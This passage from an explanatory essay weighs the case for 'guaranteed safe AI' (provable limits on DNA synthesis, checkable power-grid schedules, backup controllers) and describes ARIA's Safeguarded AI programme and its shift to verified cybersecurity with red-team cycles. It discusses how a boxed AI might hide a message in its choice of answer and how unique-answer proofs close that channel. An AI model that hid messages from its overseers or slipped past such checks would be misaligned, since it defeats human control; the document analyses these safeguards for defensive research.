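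The dispute about DNA synthesis involves both modelling and specification. Tegmark, Omohundro and their co-authors suggest machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Dickson objects that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Supporters reply that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and to refuse to make the virus if so. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and supporters accept that even this check is beyond current methods. The reply makes the modelling easier by changing the specification from "harmless" to "unable to enter human cells". But the new specification doesn't cover toxins, crop diseases or DNA inserted into cells by gene editing, which is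 one of Dickson's examples.

For misinformation, specification is clearly the main problem. Dickson observes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so it is unclear what a specification should forbid. Supporters largely concede this. They don't recommend guaranteed safe AI for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds therefore accuses them of inconsistency, for citing closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible and powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Supporters answer that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would also limit the damage other AI systems could do.

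Hatfield-Dodds also argues that proving anything about the billions of numbers inside a large AI model is hopeless. Supporters agree, but they intend to prove things about the system's outputs, or about a smaller controller, so this objection doesn't affect their main proposal. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can reveal that that model is wrong.

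Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Supporters reply that AI assistants will speed up all three. Progress since then partly supports both sides, because AI can now draft specifications as well as proofs, but people still have to validate the drafts.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesis machine can't easily tell whether the proof describes the machine that arrived. This problem has little to do with any of these costs. Supporters suggest cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would need their own specifications, though narrow ones.

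### Accepting only answers that software can check

The strongest argument for guaranteed safe AI is that people could isolate a powerful system and accept only answers that a small, trusted program can check, without having to define harm. For example, the system could propose a schedule for a power grid, with a proof that no line will carry more than its permitted load. Supporters would also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or withhold it, so it couldn't hide a message in its choice of answer. The specification would concern loads and voltages, and AI could help draft it.

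The proof could also cover only the next few moments. It would only have to show that a simple backup controller could still take over safely. The software would repeat the proof after each step and switch to the backup if it failed.

The best case against the approach is that nobody can state a uniquely correct answer for most useful work. People use AI to write, give advice, negotiate and carry out loosely defined projects. A developer that released only checkable answers would have to compete with others that offered these services. If the same system were also available without the restriction, the proof about the power grid would not make its other uses safe.

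### What ARIA chose to verify

ARIA's experience supports part of this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains that it originally planned to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

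Fast progress in AI was the main reason for the change. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for this work because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. Developers had made powerful models openly available, contrary to one of the programme's original assumptions. The programme's £59 million budget includes £22 million for eight projects that use AI to verify software and hardware.

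One of the earlier projects gives an idea of how much labour a physical domain requires. A team had to interview more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and build mathematical models of its processes before it could identify the best uses of AI in the industry's supply chains.

Cybersecurity is a narrower subject. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks sent purely as bits over a wire can exploit only a bounded set of behaviours, which could in principle be fully described. Such attacks exclude deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that attacks sent purely as bits account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

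Even here, some of the specifications don't exist yet. How a processor should behave is often described only in hundreds of pages of prose, whose ambiguities come to light when two manufacturers' chips behave differently. ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that attackers may use methods nobody anticipated, and that the assumptions behind a proof may fail in practice. Ammann expects people to spend more time auditing specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs.

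The call therefore includes a separate team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the developers spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the developers use the last week to review the results and choose the next target. The projects are due to run until November 2027. The attackers' reports, if ARIA publishes them, could show how often a verified system fails because of its specification and how often because of something outside the proof.
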